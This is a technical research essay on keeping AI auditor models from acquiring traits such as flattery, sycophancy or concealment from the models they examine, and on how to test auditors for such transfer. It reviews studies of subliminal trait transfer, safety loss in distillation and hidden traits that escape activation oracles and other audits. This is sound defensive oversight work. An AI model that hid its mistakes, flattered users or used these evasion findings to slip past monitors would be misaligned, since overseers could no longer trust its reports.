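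## Limiting what reaches the auditor and what it keeps

Building an auditor on an older or unrelated base model keeps it from starting out with the examined model's traits. A developer can also keep it from acquiring them later by restricting what it trains on, what it receives during an audit, and what happens to the records afterwards. Researchers have tested only a few of these restrictions on auditors. The case for the rest depends on results from student models and groups of agents, or on reasoning alone.

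### Freezing the auditor before the audit

The developer should finish training the auditor before it receives anything from the examined model, and leave its weights unchanged afterwards. This prevents the auditor from picking up traits through training during that audit. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles were worse at naming a hidden word if they had trained on a model that was hiding it. Training on a model with a different secret also made the oracles somewhat worse, so developers shouldn't adapt an auditor to one model and then use it to examine another.

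Freezing also saves compute, since each oracle in that study took about 18 hours to train on an A100 GPU. But a frozen oracle is less accurate when the representations of the model it examines have drifted.

A reader from another model family needs an adapter to translate the activations, and the developer can train the adapter while leaving the reader unchanged. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) kept Llama 3.1 8B frozen and trained an adapter that multiplies each activation by one number and adds one learned vector, for 4,097 trained numbers in total. The model then identified the topic of an activation vector 79% of the time, compared with 1% without training and 94% with an adapter of 16.8 million numbers. The small adapter can't store much, but it could still hold a trait because the vector it adds is as large as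 a steering vector. Any influence from the adapter ends when the developer removes it.

### Passing a narrower signal

Fixed weights don't prevent influence at run time, so the developer's next step is to give the auditor less than the full activation, such as a probe's score, the names of the most active features, or a short description.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a reader with such a restriction. An encoder reduces each activation of Llama 3.1 8B to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and a second copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter answers questions from those concepts alone. On questions about what the model had assumed about a user, such as their gender, this reader was about as accurate as one that received whole activations. On one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful help), the reader recognised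 what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. But on another type, removing the restriction more than tripled the reader's success.

The restriction also makes the reader's answers easier to check, because an investigator can look at the few concepts behind each one. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the reader's answers gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. A concept related to legal contexts and responsibility was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases, which supports the reader's answer but doesn't prove it.

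The form of the signal matters as well as its size. The encoder turns the chosen concepts back into a vector, which the software inserts into the reader's activations. If flattery is among the strongest concepts, this vector could steer the reader towards flattery more strongly than the original activation would. Passing the names of the concepts as text avoids this.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) suggests how much accuracy a developer might lose. In a test on hidden words, an activation oracle scored 0.79 on average. An agent that needs no special training, and looks up stored entries with similar activations, scored 0.73. A language model guessing from sparse autoencoder features scored only 0.51. Probes can do better on a question they were trained to answer. In Donnelly and colleagues' study of unspoken test awareness, the best linear probe was slightly more accurate than the oracle. But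 an auditor that receives only probe scores will miss any trait the developer hadn't thought of.

### How much each signal can carry

A dictionary of 32,768 features has $2^{15}$ entries, so naming one takes 15 bits. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token of text takes 17 bits.

| What the auditor receives about one token | Calculation | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 4,096 numbers × 16 bits | 65,536 |
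| Description in words | 500 tokens × 17 bits | 8,500 |
| Feature labels | 20 labels × 15 bits | 300 |
| Answer of a yes-or-no probe | 1 bit | 1 |

These are upper limits. Fluent text carries much less than 17 bits per token, because many words are predictable from the ones before. The 20 labels carry only about 239 bits if their order carries no information. Including the strength of each feature raises the total. For example, 16 concepts with a 16-bit strength each, as in Huang and colleagues' reader, come to $16 \times (15 + 16) = 496$ bits.

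Even a low-capacity signal can be unsafe. Fifteen bits are enough to pick out one trait from a list of 32,768. Small signals also add up if the auditor trains on them, and a million one-bit verdicts contain as many bits as 15 raw activations. Logit-linear selection, described earlier, can pass on a trait this way with at most one bit per answer pair.

Suppose each training example pushes the auditor towards a trait by a small average amount $\mu$, with random variation $\sigma$ around it. After $n$ independent examples, the total push is $n\mu$ and the random part is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

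$$\frac{n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If $\mu$ is 1% of $\sigma$, nobody could detect the effect of a single example. The ratio of accumulated effect to accumulated noise reaches 1 after 10,000 examples and 10 after a million.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured this build-up in students trained on number lists. For each list, they calculated a preference gap, which is how much more likely the student's base model is to produce the list under a prompt that states the trait than under neutral prompts. The gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on that list moved the student towards the trait. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement towards the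 trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Comparing ten averages instead of 1,000 single lists would itself raise the correlation, but training also averages over examples, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for a finished model.

A frozen auditor doesn't build up anything in this way, so a narrow signal only has to limit the influence within one audit.

### Filtering shared hidden states

Another option is to remove the unwanted part of a large hidden state before passing it on. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that share key-value caches. Each agent has some private information, such as details about a user, and a filter changes the agent's cache before another agent receives it. During training, an adversary tries to reconstruct the private information from the filtered cache, while the filter learns to prevent this while preserving the agents' performance on their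 shared task. In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, the filter reduced the success rate of attacks on one privacy benchmark from 87% to 22%. The task score fell from 0.72 to 0.71, and helpfulness fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

LCGuard would do little to prevent disposition transfer in an audit, and it might hide evidence. It protects the sender's private information from the receiver, but in an audit the sender is the model being examined, and the developer wants the receiver to find what that model conceals. A disposition isn't a private input either, so a tendency to flatter could pass through the filter unchanged.

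A developer could retrain the filter against an adversary that tries to detect flattery, which would require examples of flattery. If this worked, the auditor could no longer find flattery in the filtered cache. The same would be true of any other trait, so the method makes more sense for traits that the developer already knows about and isn't investigating. In its present form, LCGuard could also protect users' personal details when the suspect has processed real conversations.

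### Separating one audit from the next

The auditor should receive the suspect's work in a new conversation, in a user message that attributes it to another model. Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient when the layout implied that they had produced the work. A new conversation also keeps the auditor from continuing from the suspect's cache. In experiments by Baser and colleagues, continuing from another model's cache made the receiving model less resistant to planted instructions. Starting a new conversation takes more computation, because the auditor has to process the whole transcript again.

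Between audits, the developer should delete the conversation, the cache and any notes the auditor has written. Deleting only the conversation may not be enough, since the agents in *Mind Viruses* saved an idea to files and took it up again after their context had been wiped. Deleting the notes is a precaution, because nobody has shown that an auditor carries a trait from one audit to another through them. The auditor also loses what it learned about investigating models, though people could recover some of that by writing general lessons into its instructions.

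A second auditor that sees only the first one's report gets no activations and none of the suspect's own text, apart from any quotations. Weckbecker and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that influence weakens at each step, since the animal preferences they studied faded along a chain of agents. But a false belief can pass through a report more easily than a faint preference can, and the second auditor can't notice anything the report leaves out. Requiring a transcript and token number for every claim would help, because a person could then check the original.

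### Keeping audit records out of training data

An audit produces transcripts, reasoning traces, descriptions of activations, verdicts and reports. A developer may want to use these to train a better auditor, or to train the next model to avoid the mistakes they document. Either use makes it possible again for training to pass on the examined model's traits, and the second could pass them to a model that has nothing to do with auditing.

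The records of ordinary good behaviour are not necessarily safe. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, steered teacher models away from refusing harmful requests, then had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained students on the answers and measured how much of the teacher's loss of safety appeared in each student. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful prompts, up from 4%. Its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for a control student. The share that transferred was therefore

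$$\frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61.$$

Llama 2 was more resistant. Its student gave only 5% unsafe answers when the teacher gave 45%, but 25% when the teacher gave 94%. König and colleagues didn't include teachers steered in random directions, so some of the loss may come from disturbing the teacher in general rather than from suppressing refusal.

Reading the records won't reliably reveal this kind of problem. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On 64 of them, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%, so it is worth having one screen the records, although it will miss some effects. The search selected for data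 that is hard to judge, so typical records may be easier. But the problem also occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

It is safer to keep the records in a separate store and label each file with every model that wrote or rewrote part of it. The store should include the auditor's own reports and the verbalizer's descriptions, especially if those models share a base model with the suspect. A unique string in each file would help developers find copies that have leaked into other datasets. Keeping the records separate would mean giving up useful training data, since real examples of concealment are rare.

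### What filtering and paraphrasing let through

Developers who decide they need the data can remove passages that show the trait, which stops a model from learning it through plain imitation. But this can also remove what an auditor needs to learn, and it doesn't reliably remove hidden signals.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested an unusually strict filter. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of those that remained. They then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, this copy named it as its favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points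 for eagles and less than three for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls was not significant.

The content of the sentences made little difference. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Similarly, if an auditor shares the suspect's base model and trait, its report might be entirely accurate and still pass the trait to another copy of that base model that trains on it.

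In that experiment, the model with the trait did the paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues found that having a different model rewrite the text didn't reliably stop transfer either, though it ought to work better because it replaces the original choice of words. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded only the prompts for maths problems and left the teacher's answers unchanged. Students still acquired the teacher's trait in many configurations.

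A developer can also search the data for a hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that looks for the system prompt that would make a dataset most probable. SALVE first trains a set of vectors to take the place of a system prompt, while the model stays frozen. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. On number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method named it in 7, and the others in none.

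SALVE also found traits in some datasets that hadn't changed the student, so a positive result means a trait is present in the data, not that a model will acquire it. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher instead of prompting it. That matters for an audit because a suspect checkpoint usually has its trait in its weights, and there may be no short prompt that describes it.

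### Controlling the direction of training

If the developer knows which trait to worry about, training itself can limit it. Liu and colleagues estimate how far a student has moved towards the trait from the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of test answers. Let $\delta$ be the movement since training began. They add a penalty that applies only when $\delta$ leaves a narrow range, or corridor:

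$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left[\max(0,\ \delta - \tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\ \tau_{\text{low}} - \delta)^2\right].$$

Inside the corridor the penalty is zero, and the student trains normally. These are some of the results:

| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the corridor | Change in task accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, malicious replies | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 0.0 |
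| Qwen2.5, favourite animal owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5, favourite animal dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1, favourite animal owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.3 |

The method works well for traits that the developer can specify, and it has almost no downside in Qwen. But the students that gave malicious replies 6.4% of the time had an average $\delta$ of zero, so the measure didn't capture everything that had changed in them. Zhao and Zhong also found that a related trait can grow more than the teacher's own trait, so an auditor with a corridor for flattery might still become reluctant to criticise.

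Yanagisawa and colleagues use a penalty that doesn't require knowing the trait. It discourages the student from departing from the original model's predictions, and it applies at full strength in the first of three passes through the data, then gradually weakens. In students trained on reasoning traces, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.32 percentage points to 0.85. The students' gain in maths accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2, although Llama 3 lost 7.3 points of its gain. The trait figures are averages over all of training, including the period of full penalty, so they may understate how much of the trait the finished students acquired.

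This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that penalising the size of an adapter's weights could increase transfer. The results probably differ because their penalty limits the weights, while the other limits the outputs. A small change in the weights can be enough to carry a trait, but a student that has to keep its original predictions can't copy the teacher's faint preferences so easily. Liu and colleagues also compared their corridor with a penalty on changes in the outputs, which lowered task accuracy by about 12 points when it was strong enough to suppress malicious replies as well as the corridor did. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that an early penalty preserves more of the task than a constant one, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

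Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find an unknown trait and remove it. They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, they estimate the direction of the trait as

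$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}.$$

The idea is that a trait changes the weights in much the same way whatever the task, while the changes from skills vary between tasks. Suppose a skill has an average strength of 10 and a variance of 25, and a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. Dividing average by variance gives 0.4 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the trait stands out even though it is much weaker. The researchers can then amplify the trait's direction in the weights to see what it does, or remove it. In tests on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, they identified the traits without labels and suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance.

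To use the method on an auditor, the developer would need several kinds of records from the same suspect. The method assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks, which is false if the auditor is trained to reproduce flattering transcripts. It also always returns some direction, which could reflect a fixed verdict format instead of a trait, since the format could be just as consistent. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that varies a lot between datasets is less of a threat because students won't acquire it reliably. That is less reassuring in an audit, where concealment on just one kind of task can be serious.

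### An audit of one suspect checkpoint

Suppose a developer suspects that the training between checkpoints A and B taught a model to hide its mistakes from users. The developer builds an activation oracle from A, trains it only on A's activations, and freezes it. The developer then runs B on 200 tasks and records its activations at 50 tokens in each response, which gives 10,000 activations, or about 655 million bits.

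The oracle doesn't have to read all the activations. A probe for unreported errors first produces yes-or-no answers and a ranking of the tokens. The investigating agent receives only the answers, and the developer keeps the ranking. The agent also receives 20 feature labels for each of the 500 highest-ranked tokens. The oracle reads the raw activations of 50 of those tokens and of another 50 chosen at random. The random tokens are included because the probe can detect only the kind of concealment it was built to find. In total, the agent and the oracle receive about 6.7 million bits from the activations, or 1% of the original amount.

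| Measure | What the developer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Records a checksum of the oracle's weights before B runs | Experiments on oracles |
| Narrower signal | Sends most tokens through the probe or as labels | Experiments on the loss of accuracy; reasoning on the protection |
| Fresh context | Gives the agent B's transcripts in a user's message, as another model's work | Experiments on models judging code and actions |
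| Clearing state | Starts the oracle afresh for each question and deletes the agent's notes after the audit | Reasoning, with some support from groups of agents |
| Second auditor | Gives a model from another family only the report, then has a person check the passages it cites | Reasoning, with weak support from chains of agents |
| Separate records | Labels all files by source and excludes them from training data | Experiments on student models |

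If the budget is tight, the developer should drop the narrower signal first. Of the measures, it is the most likely to make the audit miss something, and no experiment has yet shown that raw activations change how a frozen oracle behaves.

If the developer later wants to train a new auditor on these records, it would be sensible to keep the old one unchanged and train a separate copy, with an early penalty on changes in the copy's outputs and a corridor for concealment, the trait under suspicion. Both controls have worked only on student models, so the new copy would need testing for transferred traits before it examined anything.

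## Testing an auditor for transferred traits

Nobody appears to have fully tested an auditor for traits acquired from the model it examined, but the experiments on oracles and student models supply most of what a developer would need to do so. The examined model's traits must be known at the start, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the auditor has picked them up or overlooked them.

### Planting traits and building auditors

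Suppose the developer picks three traits: flattering users, playing down risks and hiding a particular fact. The developer trains three copies of the examined model to have one trait each, and a fourth copy on similar data that contains none of the traits. The developer then builds auditors from the same base model and training recipe, giving each auditor material from only one of the four copies.

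An auditor trained on the flattering copy can be tested both on a model with the same trait and on one with a different trait, such as playing down risks, so three traits need only four groups of auditors. Bersia and Gaintseva made the same comparison, but they trained their control oracle on plain Qwen3-8B, so they couldn't tell how much of the damage comes from training on a fine-tuned model of any kind.

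Every auditor then examines and reports on new models, some with the planted traits and some without. It also does ordinary tasks, such as advising a user on a weak business plan, with and without its usual audit prompt. The developer scores the ordinary tasks for all three traits and for closely related ones, because a related trait can grow more than the original. If the auditor will review its own work once deployed, the test should include work it has just produced, because testing on a fixed set of other models' work overstates how well self-monitors perform.

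| Result, compared with the control auditors | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Misses the trait it trained on, reports the others and behaves normally | Blind spot |
| Misses every trait more often | General damage from training on a fine-tuned model |
| Shows the examined model's trait in ordinary tasks | Disposition transfer |
| No difference in reports or behaviour | No effect large enough for the test to find |

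### Telling "does not detect" from "does not report"

An auditor that fails to name a trait may not have detected it, or may have detected it and left it out of its answer. A free answer can't distinguish these cases, so a test can also give the auditor the easier task of scoring a list of candidate answers. Torrielli and colleagues had their oracles score 20 candidate words. In cases where the free answer had named none of the words, scoring ranked the right one first a third to a half of the time. The oracles evidently had more information than their free answers included.

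The most sensitive check is a classifier, or probe, that the developer trains on the auditor's own activations, but it can be too sensitive. When the examined models were answering unrelated questions such as arithmetic, Bersia and Gaintseva's classifiers still identified the hidden word from a late layer 70% of the time for the base oracle and 67% for the leaf oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. The base oracle never named the word on those questions. Finding the word with a probe when the auditor doesn't name it is therefore not enough to establish a blind spot, because by that standard the control oracle would have one too. The developer should check whether the gap between probe and report is wider in the exposed auditors than in the controls.

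The classifier also has to learn the trait rather than the identity of the model that has it. A random split of the data, like Bersia and Gaintseva's, doesn't ensure this, so it is safer to test the classifier on models it wasn't trained on. The developer could plant each trait in four copies of the examined model, train the classifier on activations from two and test it on the other two. Bersia and Gaintseva found that, on the examined models themselves, classifiers trained under one fine-tuning recipe worked under many others, so at least part of the signal they detect does seem to represent the word.

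### How many trials and how many auditors

The number of trials depends on how large an effect the developer wants to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true success rates of two groups of auditors. For a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups are equal, and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

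independent trials. The cross oracles named the hidden word 71% of the time and the own oracles 35%. With these rates, the bracket is $0.206 + 0.228 = 0.434$ and the squared difference is 0.130, so 27 trials per group are enough. If exposure had lowered the rate only from 71% to 61%, the squared difference would be 0.01 and each group would need about 350.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and repeated trials with one auditor are not. Training involves chance, so two auditors trained with the same recipe and data can still differ. If one happens to be bad at naming "leaf", it will be bad at it in all 350 trials, and the result will look like an effect of exposure. Bersia and Gaintseva collected about 300 sets of activations from each examined model in each situation, but trained every oracle with a single random seed. Their averages over five words therefore come from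 only five own oracles for each fine-tuning recipe.

With $k$ auditors in a group and $m$ trials for each, the variance of the group's average is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{km},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between auditors. More trials shrink only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 percentage points and each auditor does 100 trials. Telling 71% from 61% then takes about 20 auditors per group. Raising the number of trials to 10,000 per auditor lowers that only to about 16. For 71% and 35%, the formula gives two auditors per group, although three would be a more sensible minimum because two give a very poor estimate of how much auditors vary.

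Each of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles took 18 GPU-hours, so two groups of 20 would need 720 GPU-hours, and two groups of three would need 108. A developer therefore has enough compute to look for a severe blind spot but may have to accept missing a mild one. It might help to train auditors in pairs, one exposed and one control, with the same random seed and order of examples, so that some of the chance variation cancels out.

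The traits tested are also a sample. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle's accuracy could differ tenfold from one secret word to another, so they checked their ranking of methods by resampling whole words, and then words and prompts together, instead of single answers. The developer could do the same here by drawing auditors and traits at random from those tested, with replacement, recalculating the difference each time, and counting how often it disappears.

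### Predicting transfer before training

Since training dozens of auditors takes so much compute, it would be useful to know in advance whether a given set of training data will pass on a trait. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, proposes a measure called coverage. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquired the trait, and let $d_0$ be the first update that the planned training would make to the student. Coverage is the cosine of the angle between them:

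$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d_0\cdot\Delta}{\lVert d_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

For example, if the trait changed two weights equally, $\Delta$ is $(1,1)$. If the training data reveal only the change in the first weight, $d_0$ points along $(1,0)$ and coverage is 0.71. The theorem on subliminal learning guarantees only that the first step doesn't point away from the teacher. Coverage measures how much of that step is in the teacher's direction, and computing it takes one gradient calculation and no training.

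Madl tested coverage in the small digit-reading network in which students copy only the teacher's spare outputs. Across 54 kinds of random-noise images, coverage had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with the students' later accuracy on digits. It also separated students that would exceed 30% accuracy from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.997. The size of the first update predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.36.

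Madl then predicted student accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, with an average error of 5.9 percentage points. One kind had only fine detail, and Madl had expected it to produce little transfer. Its coverage was 0.056, which corresponded to a predicted accuracy of 81.5%, and the students reached 82.5%. Transfer can therefore be strong even when coverage looks tiny, so the measure is useful only after calibration on the same kind of model.

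Withholding the trait's own outputs from the student worked much less well in language models. Madl trained teachers to favour one word, then had students copy the teacher's probabilities for every word except that one. The favourite word still became far more likely. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar output vectors, so when the favourite was "seven", a student that learned to raise the probabilities of "eight" and "nine" also raised the probability of "seven". With ten brand names as favourites, the probability of the withheld name in neutral contexts rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value.

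Coverage did not reflect how this kind of transfer works. When Madl replaced the student's base model with a separately trained relative of the teacher's, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the student picked up at least as much of the preference in all eight comparisons. Across 50 favourite words, coverage predicted transfer well in Pythia-1B (AUROC 0.94) but no better than chance in a Qwen model (0.49). A developer who had calibrated coverage on Pythia and trusted it on Qwen would have declared many unsafe datasets safe.

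These results also qualify the earlier advice to use a different base model. The preference passed at full strength to RedPajama-3B, which came from a separate training run and shared only its tokenizer with the teacher's model. However, the data still contained close relatives of the missing word, so this is more like learning from content than from meaningless numbers. When Madl used number lists with a favourite digit, the digit's probability reached only 0.017. Deleting a name or phrase from an auditor's training transcripts therefore doesn't remove the associated preference.

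The most worrying result concerns sycophancy, meaning agreement with users whether or not they are right. Madl measured it as the increase in a model's agreement with false claims minus the increase in its agreement with true ones, so that a general habit of saying yes would cancel out. Madl trained the student to match a sycophantic teacher's probabilities in conversations containing factual claims, leaving words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" out of the loss. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. This is less surprising than transfer through numbers, because the prompts contained the situation that triggers the behaviour, but it is close to what happens when an auditor trains on cleaned transcripts.

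According to Madl, four audits in two model families failed to detect the sycophancy. Coverage was slightly positive but too uniform to support a threshold. A scan for words that had become unusually likely flagged the student as odd, but removing those words left the sycophancy unchanged. Comparing students trained at high and low numerical precision, which helps with word preferences, also failed. A search for prompts that would expose hidden behaviour failed too, although Madl ran it on models with a backdoor.

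| Where the trait resides | Coverage before training | Checks on the finished student |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of the small digit network | Predicts transfer very well | Testing it on digits shows the transfer |
| Relations between words in the vocabulary | Unreliable from one model to another | A scan of word probabilities finds the favourite word |
| Hidden layers of a language model | Weakly positive, with no usable threshold | General scans fail, but a direct test of sycophancy finds it |

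Madl classifies only the digit-network result as having conventional statistical power. The language-model results are repeated demonstrations, and the sycophancy measure used about 20 facts. None of the students was an auditor. Before training an auditor to imitate transcripts, a developer could still compute coverage and treat a high value as a warning. Even if the value is low, the developer should test the auditor's behaviour, especially for traits like sycophancy.

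### Comparing a finished model with its earlier self

Behavioural tests find only the traits the developer thought to test for. Two recent methods compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from to search for unknown traits.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduce the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random texts, record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and average the difference between the two versions at each position. This average often relates to the fine-tuning even though the texts don't. They translate it into likely words, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it represents. One of their models had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With the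 difference added, it wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also ask both versions of the model five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with planted traits. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activations did so for 39%. For the cat model, the first agent found the preference without asking any questions.

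The trace probably exists because all the fine-tuning examples shared a topic, so the model could lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, even when that text was only one part in eleven of the mix. When the mix was half unrelated text, the agents mostly failed. General chat training left little or no trace.

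An auditor's narrow training complicates this method. If the developer compares an auditor with its base model, the difference will probably be full of words about auditing, which could hide a fainter trait. Comparing an exposed auditor with a control auditor should remove most of the effect of audit training. Nobody has tried this, and it might need many auditors in each group to average out chance differences.

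The weight lens, from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, doesn't run the fine-tuned model at all. For each candidate word $w$, the researchers calculate a direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents it in the original model. They then measure how much of the LoRA update points along that direction. If $\Delta W_m$ is the update to weight matrix $m$, the score is

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m\rVert^2.$$

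The lens ranked 12,688 English words for each of 30 students that had acquired a favourite animal or colour from number lists. It put the right word first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Among the other six, it ranked "kitten" ahead of "cat" for the five cat students and "turquoise" ahead of "teal" for the remaining one. When the candidates were 30 animals or colours, the lens put the right one first for 25 students, while asking the students and ranking the candidates by their answer probabilities did so for at most 17.

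Some word always scores highest, even in a model with no trait, so scores must be compared with those of controls. The researchers measured how far each word's score exceeded its average in ten students of a teacher without a trait. Each student's largest value perfectly separated 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones (AUC 1.000). The four groups of auditors described above would supply the same kind of comparison.

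The lens is weaker on attitudes than on topics. For 19 students whose teachers hated an animal or colour, the hated thing was never among the top ten words, and its median rank was 1,033. The top words were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful". When the candidates were phrases and the score was slightly different, "hate owl" or its equivalent came first for 11 of the 19. Flattery and concealment are more like attitudes than topics, so if an auditor had acquired them, the lens results might be hard to interpret.

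The lens might be able to detect blind spots, but nobody has tested this. Its score is a squared size, so it doesn't depend on whether the update makes a word more or less likely. If training taught the leaf oracle to suppress "leaf", the word could score highly even though the oracle avoids it. The oracle is a LoRA adapter of rank 64, and the lens still worked on most students of that rank.

### Confidence and general reading ability

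Exposure could also change how much a developer can trust the auditor's answers. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On the hidden-word task, Torrielli and colleagues measured how well each kind of score separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence score | Range over four oracles | What it needs |
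|---|---|---|
| The number the oracle writes | 0.40 to 0.53 | One follow-up question |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72 to 0.89 | Twenty answers |
| Scores for 20 candidate words | 0.92 to 0.96 | A list that includes the right answer |

In a real audit, the developer usually has no list of possible secrets, so agreement among samples is the best general method. Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases.

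An oracle that has learned to ignore a word can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement among its answers offers little protection against a blind spot. An agreement threshold that works for the control auditors may therefore be wrong for the exposed ones. Torrielli and colleagues tuned the sampling method with five labelled secret words, so checking each group separately wouldn't take many planted traits.

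The developer also needs to know whether exposure has made an auditor worse at reading activations in general. They can check this with AObench, a set of 11 tests from Bauer and colleagues. Its tasks include detecting sycophancy, predicting a hidden number and recognising that a model is about to change its mind. The scoring penalises invented details and vague answers.

In most such tests, an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text alone, as any outside reader could. One AObench test controls for this by taking activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier passages. An oracle that relies only on the tokens would give the same answer in both cases. Bauer and colleagues' improved training recipe raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, so an exposed auditor could score well above or below a control.

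AObench's developers warn that the language models grading open-ended answers are inconsistent and that some scores depend on how a question is phrased. They advise reading an oracle's answers as well as its scores. AObench also doesn't test the auditor's own conduct, so an auditor that had started to flatter users could still get a normal score.

### How the planting affects the result

All of these tests assume that a planted trait resembles one that arises by accident. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show that planting the same trait twice can give very different results. They built 61 models with three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each trait with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, for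 each trait, the models showed it about equally often.

The models' visible behaviour was similar, but activation oracles and other tools found the trait much more easily in some than in others. The ranking of methods also changed from one trait to another. Traits were often hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This method is also closer to how an unintended trait would arise.

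Distillation made traits even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained student models on answers from the models with planted traits, using a different base model to avoid subliminal learning. Oracles identified the trait in 16.3% of tests on the students, compared with 41.1% on the models with directly planted traits. When the teacher had acquired its trait through preference training, oracles identified it in only 5.6% of tests on the student.

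Szablewski and colleagues also got mixed results from adding unrelated data, which had almost erased the traces in the experiments of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the trait harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, while Minder and colleagues kept the number of trait examples constant, and some of their models learned the planted facts less well when they added unrelated text.

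In the evidence on blind spots, the large gap between own and cross oracles came from examined models that had trained only on the word game. Narrow planting puts the trait's signal into nearly every activation, so it would exaggerate the blind spot if the oracles learned to ignore a signal that was always present. It also makes traits easier for a control auditor to find, which widens the gap further. A trait that developed during a model's main training might cause a smaller blind spot and be harder for every auditor to detect.

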